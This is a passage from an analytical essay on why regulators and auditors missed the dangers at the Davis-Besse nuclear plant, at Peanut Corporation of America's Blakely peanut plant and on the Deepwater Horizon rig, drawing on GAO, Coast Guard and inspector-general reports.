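NRC staff drafted an order anyway, on the grounds that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. At the end of November the agency told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade it not to issue one. The next day FirstEnergy made an offer with three main parts:

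- It would refuel early, shutting down no later than February 16.
- It would lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to slow the cracking.
- It would assign a specific operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off.

The NRC accepted within several days. One official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", since running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly affect a crack. NRC staff did think a dedicated operator would make a real difference, but they later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone who also had other work.

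Nobody recorded the meeting at which the NRC decided to let the plant keep running, and the agency did not explain its reasons in writing until a year later. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency acted in large part because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the records to settle the question.

### The risk estimate

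Some officials said they had relied on a calculation of how likely an accident was. It had four steps:

1. The NRC estimated that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water about once in 50 years.
2. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such a loss would damage the core, which was about 1 in 370.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year.
4. For the seven weeks from December 31 to February 16, the NRC put the chance at about 1 in 200,000.

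(Seven weeks at the rate in step 3 would in fact be closer to 1 in 140,000. The NRC may have rounded, or used slightly different inputs.)

GAO hired three professors of nuclear engineering to review the estimate. They found that it exceeded the NRC's own guidelines. When a company asks to change its license, the NRC will generally refuse if the change adds 1 in 100,000 or more to the yearly chance of core damage. The Davis-Besse figure was more than five times that. For temporary exceptions, NRC guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. Davis-Besse's normal risk of core damage was between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 15,000 a year, so the nozzle problem roughly doubled it.

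The professors also thought the true risk was higher than the estimate. The NRC had counted only cracks that run around a nozzle and might snap it off. The crack in nozzle 3 ran lengthwise, and the danger came from acid that leaked out of it and corroded the head. The calculation did not include this corrosion. It also gave no margin of error, and the professors believed a proper one would have been so wide that the estimate was of questionable value.

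The evidence suggests that the NRC should have considered corrosion in 2001. After a nozzle leaked at the Bugey plant in 1991, French regulators worried about acid corroding the head as well as about broken nozzles, and required plants to remove the insulation and inspect the head at every refueling. The American industry considered the same danger in 1993 and concluded that routine walk-around inspections would find a leak before it did much damage. The NRC accepted this without checking whether the plants' inspections were good enough. In a 1994 memo, the NRC acknowledged that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but relied on analyses suggesting that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. The NRC task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse had been preventable and made 51 recommendations.

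NRC officials defended the estimate by saying that the extra risk was temporary, that the agency had accepted much higher risks at other plants, and that it made about 1,500 licensing decisions a year by the same process. The NRC also objected to GAO's statement that the estimate exceeded accepted levels. GAO replied that some of the agency's staff seemed to be confusing the yearly risk with the risk over seven weeks. The estimate is over the limit on either measure.

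GAO wanted the NRC to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC refused, saying its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases and its most senior managers should decide the rest after consulting their experts.

GAO said it did not necessarily question the outcome of the decision, given how little the NRC knew and that no accident followed. The second reason is weak, because even a very dangerous plant would probably run for seven weeks without an accident. By December the acid had been corroding the head for years, so a shutdown order would have revealed the hole seven weeks earlier but would not have prevented it.

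### False statements and the court cases

The NRC complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily a regulator must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. GAO answered that the NRC had chosen to rely on FirstEnergy, knew of several signs of trouble, and could have asked for more information about the head. GAO had not examined FirstEnergy's conduct, because NRC investigators and the Justice Department were already doing so.

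Those investigations supported part of the NRC's complaint. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest it had ever proposed. In January 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while trying to persuade it that Davis-Besse could safely run past the end of 2001. Many of these statements were about how thoroughly the company had inspected and cleaned the head in earlier years. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million, and in return the Justice Department put off prosecuting it. Juries later convicted an engineering manager and a systems engineer of misleading the NRC, and acquitted a consultant. Neither convicted man went to prison.

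The $28 million was small compared with the cost of the corrosion. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, operations and replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refueling shutdown. If the managers postponed the larger inspection openings to save money, the delay cost the company far more than it saved.

The false statements help explain why the NRC accepted the February date. NRC staff would have found it much harder to agree if they had known that boric acid had hidden part of the head from view at each of the last three refuelings. But when the company made these statements in the fall of 2001, NRC inspectors had known about the clogged filters for about three years, and at least one had known about the deposits on the head since April 2000. The NRC could also have asked to see FirstEnergy's videotapes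 of the head from 1996, 1998 and 2000 before it agreed to wait.

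## How did Peanut Corporation of America earn "superior" audit ratings?

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sold peanut butter, peanut paste and chopped nuts to other food companies. In 2008 and 2009 its products caused a salmonella outbreak with at least 714 recorded illnesses and nine deaths, which investigators traced mainly to its plant in Blakely, Georgia. Two private auditing firms had given that plant high scores in the spring of 2008. One rated it "superior" after a visit of less than a day. PCA paid for the visit and knew about it in advance, and the auditor did not ask to see the company's salmonella test results. Nestlé had sent its own auditors to PCA plants in 2002 and 2006 and rejected the company both times.

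### The outbreak

When 677 illnesses had been recorded, federal officials estimated that these were only about 3% of the actual number, which would make the total about 22,500. Because PCA mostly supplied ingredients, its customers had to recall crackers, cookies, ice cream and snack bars. Kansas State University puts the final count at more than 3,900 products.

Roasting kills salmonella if the peanuts get hot enough. A peanut plant must therefore make sure that its roaster heats them enough, and keep the roasted nuts away from raw nuts, dirty water and animals. In January 2009, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators at the Blakely plant found mold on the walls and ceiling of a cooler where PCA stored peanut butter, and cockroaches in a washroom next to the production area. They also found salmonella in two places, one of them three feet from finished peanut butter. Bart Stupak,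 the Michigan congressman who led the congressional investigation, described these findings at the hearing printed as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009).

### The audits compared

| Auditor | Plant and date | Who paid | Advance notice | Saw salmonella results? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIB International | Blakely, March 2008 | PCA | Yes | No | 910 out of 1,000, "superior" |
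| NSF Cook & Thurber | Blakely, April 2008 | The insurer AIG | None, according to PCA | Unclear | 91 out of 100 |
| Nestlé's own staff | Blakely, 2002 | Nestlé | Unclear | Unclear | Rejected as a supplier |
| Nestlé's own staff | Plainview, Texas, 2006 | Nestlé | Unclear | Unclear | Rejected as a supplier |

Kellogg, one of PCA's largest customers, required a yearly audit of the Blakely plant but let PCA choose and pay the auditor. PCA used AIB International, formerly the American Institute of Baking. The fullest account of AIB's March 2008 visit is a New York Times investigation, which Marler Clark, a law firm that represents victims of food poisoning, reprinted as *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009). AIB's auditor, Eugene Hatfield, had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was worried about this and asked for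 more time, but PCA agreed to pay for longer visits only in future years.

Hatfield was checking whether the plant followed "good manufacturing practices", the FDA's minimum rules for clean buildings, equipment and handling. He confirmed that PCA had a system for testing its products but did not ask for the salmonella results, so he did not learn that some were positive. The FDA (2009) later listed the lots that had tested positive, including peanut paste that PCA had made on January 25, 2008, two months before his report.

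The Times called Hatfield an expert in fresh produce. James Munyon, AIB's president, answered in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) that Hatfield had 30 years in the food industry and extensive experience with peanuts. Either way, Hatfield did not know about the plant's most serious hazard. After news of the outbreak broke, he wrote to a food safety expert that he "never thought that this bacteria would survive in the peanut butter type environment". Yet salmonella in peanut butter from a ConAgra plant 70 miles from Blakely had caused another national outbreak in 2007.

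According to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, Hatfield did criticize open containers of product in his report, and he recommended sealing gaps in the support beams where PCA mixed peanut butter. Munyon said that AIB and NSF had been concerned about mold, maintenance, possible cross-contamination and a lack of leadership in quality assurance. PCA's technical manager had left, and the director of janitorial work and sanitation had taken over the job. Buyers might have hesitated if they had read the whole report rather than just the score of 910 out of 1,000.

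NSF's score was just as hard to interpret. An NSF vice president told Supermarket News that NSF's auditors found 21 areas of noncompliance but still gave the plant 91 out of 100. NSF officials said this was a low score for one of their audits. But Munyon said NSF labeled it "exceeds expectations/excellent", so a buyer would have needed to know NSF's usual scores to see that 91 was low.

High ratings seem to have been normal at AIB too. A blogger who followed the congressional hearings for Daily Kos reported that AIB rated 98% of its clients "superior" or "excellent". This figure is secondhand, but if it is right, AIB withheld a high rating from only two of every 100 clients. If five of those 100 had dangerous plants, at least three of the five got a high rating, so the auditors caught at most 40% of the dangerous plants. If only one or two were dangerous, a careful auditor could have given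 just as many high ratings without missing a dangerous plant.

PCA paid AIB for its audit, which may explain part of the high rating but probably not all of it. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) argues that a conflict of interest is built into any system in which the audited company pays the auditor, and experiments on auditor pay suggest that the effect can be large. But AIG paid for the NSF audit and then sold PCA insurance against the cost of a recall. AIG stood to lose money if the plant was dangerous, yet NSF's auditors gave it nearly the same score as AIB's.

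### When AIB visited, and the "lucky guy" email

AIB audited Blakely in 2007 and March 2008 and rated it "superior" both times. Hatfield had won the business himself by contacting the plant's managers in 2007. Munyon said it was not unethical for auditors to solicit work from plants they would then audit, because AIB paid them a salary rather than a commission. However, audits brought in nearly half of AIB's income.

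An email to Sammy Lightsey, the manager of the Blakely plant, became the best-known evidence that Hatfield was too friendly with the company. Hatfield wrote, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor," and said that they needed to arrange an audit. Stupak read the email out at a second hearing on March 19 and said that the audit had resulted in a "superior" rating (*Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*, 2009).

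The dates show that Stupak was wrong about this. Hatfield said he sent the email on December 22, 2008, almost nine months after the March 27 report with the "superior" rating. Munyon said that Hatfield was arranging the next yearly audit, for early 2009, and that it never took place because PCA had gone out of business. His account is consistent with PCA's bankruptcy filing in February 2009. The greeting may also have been more innocent than it sounded. Lightsey's predecessor had left in June 2008, so Hatfield was probably introducing himself to a new manager.

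The email is still evidence that AIB gave notice of its visits. PCA claimed in a statement published by QSR Magazine that the private audits in 2008 were unannounced, but the Times found that the company had known Hatfield was coming. A former Blakely manager told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that staff thoroughly sanitized the plant only before AIB's yearly visits, and that "in a few weeks, things would go back to being a mess". Munyon quoted this manager to show that PCA had misled his auditor. The manager's account is also a good argument against telling a plant when the auditor will arrive.

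### Testing again until the result was negative

PCA sent product samples to outside laboratories, and company records show 12 positive results for salmonella from June 2007 onward. PCA released products after an outside firm retested them and found no contamination, according to CIDRAP News' *FDA cites problems at peanut butter plant; recall expanded* (2009). eFoodAlert's *Peanut Corporation of America Takes the Fifth* (2009) reports that PCA sometimes shipped a lot before the second result arrived.

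A negative retest does not cancel out a positive test, because salmonella is usually spread unevenly through a lot and the laboratory examines only a small part of it. Suppose that one in five samples from a contaminated lot would contain salmonella. If the first sample is positive, a second sample from the same lot will still come back negative 80% of the time. A company that retests up to twice, and ships if either retest is negative, will release the lot 96% of the time. A negative retest would be reassuring only if there was good reason to think the laboratory had made a mistake the first time.

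The laboratories had more reason than anyone to be suspicious. The president of Deibel Laboratories, which tested PCA's products, told USA Today that more than one positive in 10,000 would be a high rate for roasted peanuts (Schmit, 2009). So many of PCA's samples tested positive that Deibel moved them to a separate part of its Chicago laboratory to keep them from contaminating other samples. PCA never asked Deibel to look into the cause. Another laboratory, JLA, told PCA in 2006 that the Blakely plant had not adequately documented that its roasting killed salmonella. Both worked for PCA, and the laboratories that found salmonella reported it only to the company.

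### What government inspectors had seen

Government inspectors also visited Blakely and did little better than the private auditors. The FDA relied on Georgia's agriculture department to inspect the plant on its behalf in 2007 and 2008. The state inspectors did not test for salmonella on either visit, although both came after the ConAgra outbreak and one came a day after a PCA product had tested positive. The department's own goal was to test for salmonella once a year, but it inspected the plant twice in 2008 without doing so.

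A state inspector arrived at 9:00 a.m. on June 10, left at 12:30 p.m., and noted three violations of good retail practice (Georgia Department of Agriculture, 2008). In October, when people were already falling ill, state inspectors again reported only minor violations.

PCA did not pay these inspectors, so a conflict of interest can't explain why they missed the contamination. Like Hatfield, they had a few hours, looked mainly at the building and its equipment, and did not ask for test results. The state and the FDA first requested PCA's testing records after the outbreak. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in 2011, made such records easier for the FDA to obtain.

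The FDA's inspection in January 2009 was very different from the audits. Six FDA staff signed the findings, including two microbiologists. They knew that people had died and roughly what they were looking for. Even so, an official at a private auditing firm wrote to a colleague that the FDA "had to really pry into their documentation" to uncover the additional test results.

### "Never intended to" find fraud

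AIB's staff insisted that Hatfield had done nothing wrong. One of them told Supermarket News that an audit meant checking documents, programs and equipment "at a single point in time". Munyon said in Marler Blog's *Kellogg’s Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America “an overall superior rating”* that plants "show us only what they want to show us" and that AIB would not see a plant's internal test results unless the plant shared them.

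Art Davis argued in a food industry magazine article, *A misunderstanding of third-party audits*, that such audits cannot discover dishonesty by a supplier's senior managers and "were never intended to". An auditor is not a regulator and has no legal standing. The argument has merit. PCA's managers were hiding test results from their customers, and might well have lied to Hatfield if he had asked about them. On January 7, 2009, PCA's president, Stewart Parnell, told the head of one customer that he knew of no salmonella problems. The same day, he emailed another executive at that company about the outbreak: "I'm sure it's something we did."

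But a Kellogg spokeswoman said that the audits were also supposed to review the supplier's microbial test results, as Perishable Pundit noted at the time. Kellogg began buying from PCA in July 2007 after audits that "reported no concerns" about pathogens, according to the Associated Press (2009). The lack of reported concerns is weak evidence of safety if the auditor never looked at pathogen test results.

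Nestlé's audits are a good test of the defense, because its auditors had no legal powers either. They spent a full day at each plant, which cost about $1,800 in salaries and travel, compared with about $1,000 for AIB's audit. At Blakely in 2002, they found rodent droppings in the break room cabinets, live beetles in a processing room, a risk of cross-contamination, and no plan to deal with microbiological hazards such as salmonella. At Plainview in 2006, they found at least 50 mouse carcasses in and around the plant, and a dead pigeon near the door where peanuts came in. They didn't have to uncover a fraud to find any of this, and most of it concerned manufacturing practice, which AIB agrees its audits covered.

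The comparison is slightly unfair to AIB because the Blakely audits were six years apart. PCA may have cleaned up in the meantime, and it certainly tidied before Hatfield arrived. The droppings Nestlé saw in 2002 are weak evidence of what was visible in March 2008.

The missing salmonella plan is more telling, because a weekend of scrubbing would not have fixed it. Nestlé noticed in 2002 that PCA had no such plan, JLA warned the company about its roasting in 2006, and the FDA noted the same deficiency in 2009, so the problem was very likely there when Hatfield visited. He could have found it by asking how PCA knew that its roaster killed salmonella.

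At least one private audit apparently did record the problem. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, told PCA's customers that an earlier third-party audit of Blakely had shown that the plant had no critical control points. These are the steps, such as roasting, where a company controls a hazard. "That audit was telling you that PCA didn't have a plan to kill Salmonella," Waxman said. If he was right, the buyers' failure to read their audits closely was as much to blame as the auditing.

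So the defense is reasonable for the hidden test results but not for the roasting. It is weaker still for the Texas plant, which was not registered with the state and which the FDA had not known about. AIB gave that plant a "superior" certificate in 2008, according to an Associated Press story carried by 6abc. Nestlé's auditors had found the mice two years earlier.

Nestlé USA had no recalls, although two of its affiliates recalled an ice cream product and a nutritional bar. Kellogg lost an estimated $65 million to $70 million, enough to pay for at least 36,000 audits at Nestlé's price. Kellogg has many suppliers and could not have known which one would cause an outbreak, but it could have sent its own staff to the suppliers of high-risk ingredients. It began doing so after the outbreak.

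When the Times asked workers at the Blakely plant why they had not pursued their own concerns, they cited the plant's good audit ratings.

### Prison sentences and later outbreaks

In 2014 a federal jury convicted Parnell of conspiracy, fraud and shipping contaminated food. The evidence included certificates stating that products were free of salmonella when PCA had not tested them or tests had found it. In September 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison, an exceptionally long term for a food safety case. His brother Michael, a food broker who worked with the company, received 20 years, and Mary Wilkerson, Blakely's former quality assurance manager, received five for obstruction of justice. Two former managers of the plant, Lightsey and Daniel Kilgore, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. They received three and six years respectively.

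Auditors also gave high ratings to companies behind other outbreaks, where fraud is a much less plausible excuse. In June 2010 AIB gave Jack DeCoster's Iowa egg business a "superior" rating and a "recognition of achievement", according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?* People were already falling ill with salmonella from its eggs, and that summer DeCoster's company and another Iowa producer recalled hundreds of millions of eggs. In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating, despite noting on the front page of the report that the farm washed its melons in water without any disinfectant. Within days people began to fall ill with listeria from the melons, and 33 of them died.

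## How did Deepwater Horizon keep a clean inspection record?

Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired to drill the Macondo well, about 40 miles off Louisiana. On April 20, 2010, gas from the well exploded on the rig, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had inspected the rig on April 1 and found no violations. Its inspectors could not have seen the decisions that caused the blowout, because BP and Transocean made them later. Auditors working for the two companies stayed much longer and found that hundreds of maintenance jobs were overdue and that the manufacturer had last certified the blowout preventer in 2000, but the rig kept drilling.

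### The blowout

BP had finished drilling the well and was preparing to seal it until another crew came to produce the oil. On the night of April 19, its contractor Halliburton pumped cement to the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out, but the cement did not form a seal.

The crew tested the seal on the evening of April 20 by lowering the pressure in the well and watching the gauges. If the cement was holding, the pressure would stay low. Instead, the pressure in the drill pipe kept climbing, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. But nothing flowed from a smaller pipe that also connected to the well, so the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig attributed the high reading to a harmless effect of the heavy fluid above. They accepted the test and then replaced the heavy drilling mud with seawater, removing the weight that had been holding the oil and gas down.

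Gas reached the rig at about 9:50 p.m. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed, had blades that should have cut the drill pipe and closed the well. Engineers who later examined the preventer found that the pipe had buckled and part of it had jammed between the blades, which kept them from closing completely. The rig sank on April 22, and the well leaked for 87 days.

### The awards and bonuses

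Transocean maintained throughout the official investigation that Deepwater Horizon had been a safe rig. It pointed out that the rig had every required certificate and that MMS had given the company a Safety Award for Excellence for 2008, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*.

The award looks odd given what happened on the rig that year. In May 2008, someone opened a valve while a section of seawater pipe was missing, which had much the same effect as cutting a 12-inch hole in the bottom of the rig. As on Piper Alpha, the people operating the equipment apparently did not know what the maintenance crew had removed. Transocean evacuated the nonessential crew, and the repairs cost $920,000. In August the rig lost power and for two minutes could not hold its position over the well. If it had drifted far enough,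 it could have torn itself loose from the well. Transocean did not properly investigate either incident, and it did not have to report them to the Coast Guard because the rig was registered abroad and no one had died or been seriously injured.

On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident (an injury that keeps someone off work). A senior member of the drilling crew acknowledged that he would have been on the drill floor during key tests if he had not been showing the executives around. The U.S. Coast Guard thought the visit might also have distracted the rig's managers from the well.

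In 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, as measured by the rate and potential severity of its accidents. Its executives received about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus, which they gave to a memorial fund for the victims' families after a public outcry. Transocean could make this claim because it mostly measured personal safety. Nine of the 11 people who died worked for Transocean, but the company had about 18,000 employees, and a rate that includes each recordable injury once counts a death the same as a broken finger.

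### What MMS inspectors could see

*A New Horizon* (2010), an evaluation by the U.S. Department of the Interior's Office of Inspector General, is the most detailed account of how MMS inspected rigs. The interior secretary requested it after the blowout. Inspectors used an outdated national checklist that did not cover all the regulations. They spent much of their time on board reading the operator's own reports to check that it had done and recorded the required safety tests.

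MMS inspectors spent two hours or less aboard the rig on each visit in February, March and April 2010, according to reports the agency gave the Associated Press. The agency's policy was to inspect every drilling rig monthly, but the Associated Press counted at least 16 missed inspections of Deepwater Horizon since January 2005. Other rigs were probably inspected no more often. In 2009 MMS made 561 drilling inspections in the Gulf of Mexico, where about 100 rigs were operating, so the average rig had five or six inspections instead of 12.

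A longer inspection on April 1 would not have revealed the bad cement, because Halliburton did not pump it until 18 days later. A BP engineer sent the rig its test procedures on the morning of the blowout. The presidential commission on the spill found that MMS regulations did not require this kind of pressure test or explain how to interpret one, so an inspector on the drill floor that evening would have had no rule to apply.

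Inspectors were also unlikely to be present for critical work, because operators did not have to tell MMS when they planned to do it. Inspectors watched only what was going on when they arrived, and some operators stopped work until the inspector had left.

MMS had a better chance of catching a bad plan when engineers in its district offices reviewed BP's permit applications. But these engineers were overworked. Of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf office had approved since 2005, 20% included at least one exception to the rules. Several allowed operators to test the blades of their blowout preventers every 14 days instead of every seven. The Office of Inspector General found that some operators had not given the required justification, though it had no evidence that the workload had led engineers to approve applications improperly.

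An inspector who asked to see the blowout preventer's certificate on April 1, 2010, could have discovered that it was out of date. The industry standard called for inspection and certification every three to five years, but the manufacturer, Cameron, had last certified Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer on December 13, 2000. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Transocean had knowingly departed from a federal regulation on maintaining blowout preventers, which was one of MMS's own.

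Transocean defended its maintenance by saying that it serviced the blowout preventer according to its condition rather than on a fixed schedule, which it considered a better method. The method may be better, but Transocean had not properly documented it, and there is no evidence that the company consulted Cameron, the manufacturer, before adopting it.

### BP's audit of September 2009

In September 2009, BP sent five auditors to the rig for five days. Like Nestlé's auditors at the peanut plants, they worked for the customer and had little reason to flatter the supplier. They found 390 maintenance jobs more than 30 days overdue, many of them high priority, and estimated that the work would take 3,545 hours. That is about a month of 12-hour shifts for ten people.

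Part of this backlog may not have been real, because the maintenance system Transocean had introduced after a merger listed duplicate jobs and jobs on equipment that was not on the rig. But the auditors also tested equipment themselves. They tested three of the four bilge pumps, which remove water from the hull, and none worked properly. Of the 26 ventilation dampers they tried to operate remotely, six failed. No one on the rig could tell them which alarms the crew had overridden, or why.

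The auditors also found that parts of the blowout preventer were far past their recommended recertification date. They advised Transocean to overhaul them by the end of 2009. The U.S. Coast Guard found no evidence that Transocean had done so by the time of the blowout.

BP had also audited the rig in January 2008, and its 2009 auditors checked whether Transocean had carried out the earlier recommendations. Transocean had rejected some of them and marked others as complete when it had not properly dealt with the problem, or when the same equipment had since deteriorated again. BP had apparently not verified any of this. On March 29, 2010, the auditors reviewed progress on the 2009 recommendations and found many items still open, most of which should have taken no more than two months.

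BP kept using the rig after its auditors found problems, whereas Nestlé refused to buy from Peanut Corporation of America after its own auditors' visits. Taking the rig out of service to finish the repairs would have been expensive, as many operators in the Gulf paid between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility. BP's auditors could describe the problems accurately, but somebody else at BP had to decide whether fixing them was worth that much money.

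Finishing the maintenance would probably not have prevented the blowout. It would not have affected the cement or the misread pressure test, and an overhauled blowout preventer might still have failed to cut a buckled pipe. BP's auditors also examined Transocean's rig, while the procedure for the tests came from BP's own engineers. The audit finding most closely related to the cause was that Transocean's rig staff still needed to learn BP's standards for drilling and well operations.

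The neglected equipment mattered more once gas reached the rig. The crew routinely set some gas detectors to report gas without sounding an alarm, because false alarms woke people up. They had also bypassed a system meant to cut power to the blowout preventer's control panel if gas might be getting in. A crew member told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years". Investigators could not establish what ignited the gas, but they could not rule out poorly maintained electrical equipment.

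### Clean surveys for the flag state

Deepwater Horizon was registered in the Marshall Islands, which was therefore responsible for checking that it met international standards. The government left this work entirely to two classification societies, private organizations that survey ships and issue certificates. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) surveyed the rig itself, and Det Norske Veritas (DNV) audited how Transocean managed safety.

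ABS carried out 22 surveys of the rig in one year. It was on board in September 2009, the same month as BP's auditors, and found nothing that affected the rig's ability to prevent a fire or explosion. In December it told the Marshall Islands that the rig had no deficiencies and was in clean and acceptable condition.

The rig kept a clean record partly because ABS checked its systems separately. A surveyor inspecting one system might not look at another until its own survey was due. Transocean had also stopped using ABS to survey its drilling equipment in 2005, so by 2009 a clean ABS report was very weak evidence that this equipment was sound. The U.S. Coast Guard saw a potential conflict of interest, because owners pay classification societies such as ABS, which do only the work the owners request.

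ABS was supposed to tell DNV if it found signs that Transocean was managing safety badly. After the flooding in 2008, an ABS surveyor recorded, apparently by mistake, that this requirement did not apply to the rig. After the loss of power, according to the rig's captain, ABS said it "did not need to get involved". DNV was therefore auditing Transocean's safety management without hearing from ABS about either incident, though they were two of the best reasons to doubt that management.

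In 2009 DNV reported, not for the first time, that Transocean had not clearly stated the captain's overriding authority in an emergency, but the rig kept its certificate. Transocean put a manager in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain in charge at other times and in emergencies. After the explosions on the night of the blowout, the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well, although the emergency had put the captain in charge. The delay may not have changed the outcome, because another crew member had already tried to disconnect and failed.

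On April 21, while the rig was burning, DNV endorsed Transocean's company-wide safety certificate in Houston. DNV later explained that it had no objective evidence at the time that poor safety management had caused the accident. Nobody knew the cause that day, but the endorsement was about Transocean's management in general, and auditors had already found overdue maintenance on several of its rigs. Refusing the endorsement would have restricted Transocean's ships worldwide, and auditors may be reluctant to impose such a severe penalty.

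The Coast Guard also inspected the rig in July 2009, less than seven weeks before BP's auditors arrived. Its inspectors recorded that the fire and ventilation systems were satisfactory and issued a two-year certificate, but their notes did not identify which pumps or fans they had tested. Foreign-registered rigs received only a limited examination, and the Coast Guard admitted in its investigation that this was not enough. It thought it would probably have learned of the rig's condition and detained it if the rig had been American. It made that judgment in hindsight, though, and it is hard to be sure that a longer visit would have been enough.

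| Reviewer | Date | Result | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | July 2009 | Satisfactory | The Coast Guard's own database | A two-year certificate |
| BP's auditors | September 2009 | 390 overdue jobs; parts of the blowout preventer overdue for recertification | BP and Transocean | Numerous items still open in March 2010 |
| ABS | December 2009 | No deficiencies | The Marshall Islands | The rig kept its certificates |
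| Lloyd's Register | March 2010 | 43.6% of staff surveyed feared reprisals after an incident or near miss | Transocean | The blowout came less than four weeks later |
| MMS | April 1, 2010 | No violations | MMS | The rig kept drilling |
| ModuSpec, a rig inspection company | April 1 to 14, 2010 | Blowout preventer certificate from 2000; electrical equipment in "bad condition" | Transocean | The blowout came six days later |

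ModuSpec's five auditors began a two-week audit of the rig on the day of the last MMS inspection. They reported inoperable watertight doors, corroded pipes and leaking seals on all eight thrusters, the propellers that held the rig in position. But they were working for Transocean, and MMS had no part in the audit. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that no single organization had all the evidence of poor safety management.

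### The newspaper analysis of Transocean's record

Federal accident data also gave some reason for concern. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2010 that Transocean's rigs accounted for 73% of the deepwater drilling incidents in the Gulf that had led to federal investigations since 2008, up from about a third in the previous three years. Transocean owned fewer than half of the deepwater rigs in the Gulf.

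This is suggestive, but it is a share of incidents, not a rate, so comparing Transocean with its competitors would require knowing how many days each company's rigs spent drilling. If Transocean did 45% of the drilling, its rigs had about 3.3 times as many incidents per drilling day as everyone else's; if it did 60%, they had about 1.8 times as many. There were also few incidents, and the count weighted minor and major ones equally. Transocean's fleet grew when it merged with GlobalSantaFe, another large drilling company, in late 2007, which may explain part of the increase.

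Even the lower figure would have justified a closer look at Transocean. MMS had the incident reports and could have done this calculation itself, with better data on drilling days than a newspaper could get.

### The inspections of 29 other rigs

Six days after the blowout, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) ordered its Gulf inspectors to concentrate on the other deepwater rigs. They inspected 29 between April 27 and May 4. According to the *MMS Deepwater Drilling Rig Inspection Report* (2010), they were to carry out a complete drilling inspection, focus on the tests and repairs of the blowout preventer, and make sure that the crew had held well-control drills.

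Inspectors found four violations on the 29 rigs they checked, all on two rigs operated by Transocean. The crew of the Development Driller II had run its last two pressure tests of the blowout preventer from the same control station, although the rules required it to alternate between two. On the Deepwater Nautilus, inspectors found flammable material in a scrap metal bin, a 6-by-12-inch hole near a pump, and expired bottles of eyewash.

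One reading is that the deepwater fleet was in good condition and Deepwater Horizon was an exception. The inspectors had reason to be strict, because a rig had just sunk and the interior secretary had ordered the inspections. They also found faults as small as expired eyewash, so they evidently weren't ignoring problems.

The other reading is that MMS inspections could not detect the kind of danger that sank Deepwater Horizon. That rig had passed an inspection on April 1 and would probably have passed this one too. The inspectors were still checking equipment and records against the rules, and those checks could not show whether a crew would misread a pressure test.

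Other auditors' findings on the same rigs support the second reading. In September 2009, auditors found about 650 overdue maintenance tasks on Transocean's Discoverer Clear Leader, some of them on critical equipment. MMS inspected that ship on April 29, 2010 and reported no violations. Auditors had found in April 2009 that only 63% of the crew on the Development Driller I had the training Transocean required, and MMS passed that rig as well. Transocean may have fixed these problems before the MMS inspections, and MMS was not responsible for checking everything the other auditors did. But its clean results did not cover much of what one would want to know about a rig.

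Both readings could be partly true, since most rigs do not have blowouts in any given year. The 27 clean inspections are weak evidence either way, because dangerous rigs may have passed about as often as safe ones.

### Too few inspectors, with too little training

MMS had 55 inspectors in the Gulf for about 3,000 production facilities, or about one for every 55 facilities, in addition to the drilling rigs. On the Pacific coast it had five inspectors for 23 facilities. The Gulf inspectors also investigated accidents and did work for other agencies, including the Coast Guard. In 2009, inspectors working alone did 41% of the Gulf inspections.

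MMS had no formal training program for inspectors and did not certify them. New inspectors learned by accompanying experienced ones, for a period that varied from office to office. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) found that almost half of the inspectors surveyed did not believe they had received enough training. Some relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting. By contrast, the Bureau of Land Management, also part of the Interior Department, put its oil and gas inspectors through more than a year of training and an exam.

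Fewer than 3% of inspections in the Gulf in fiscal year 2009 were unannounced, although the law required MMS to make some visits without notice. At least 90% of the inspectors surveyed saw a critical need for more unannounced inspections. Such inspections were rare partly because Coast Guard security rules required MMS to give some facilities 24 hours' notice, and because helicopter pilots had to call ahead before landing. But in the Pacific region, 92% of inspections were unannounced, so surprise visits offshore were possible, at least where there were enough inspectors.

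These findings come mostly from interviews and surveys of MMS staff after the disaster, when many people had reason to ask for more resources. The Office of Inspector General and the Safety Oversight Board used the same interviews and surveys, so their agreement does not independently confirm the findings. Just over half of the inspectors who responded thought the inspection program was working effectively. The staffing and inspection figures are more reliable because they come from the agency's records.

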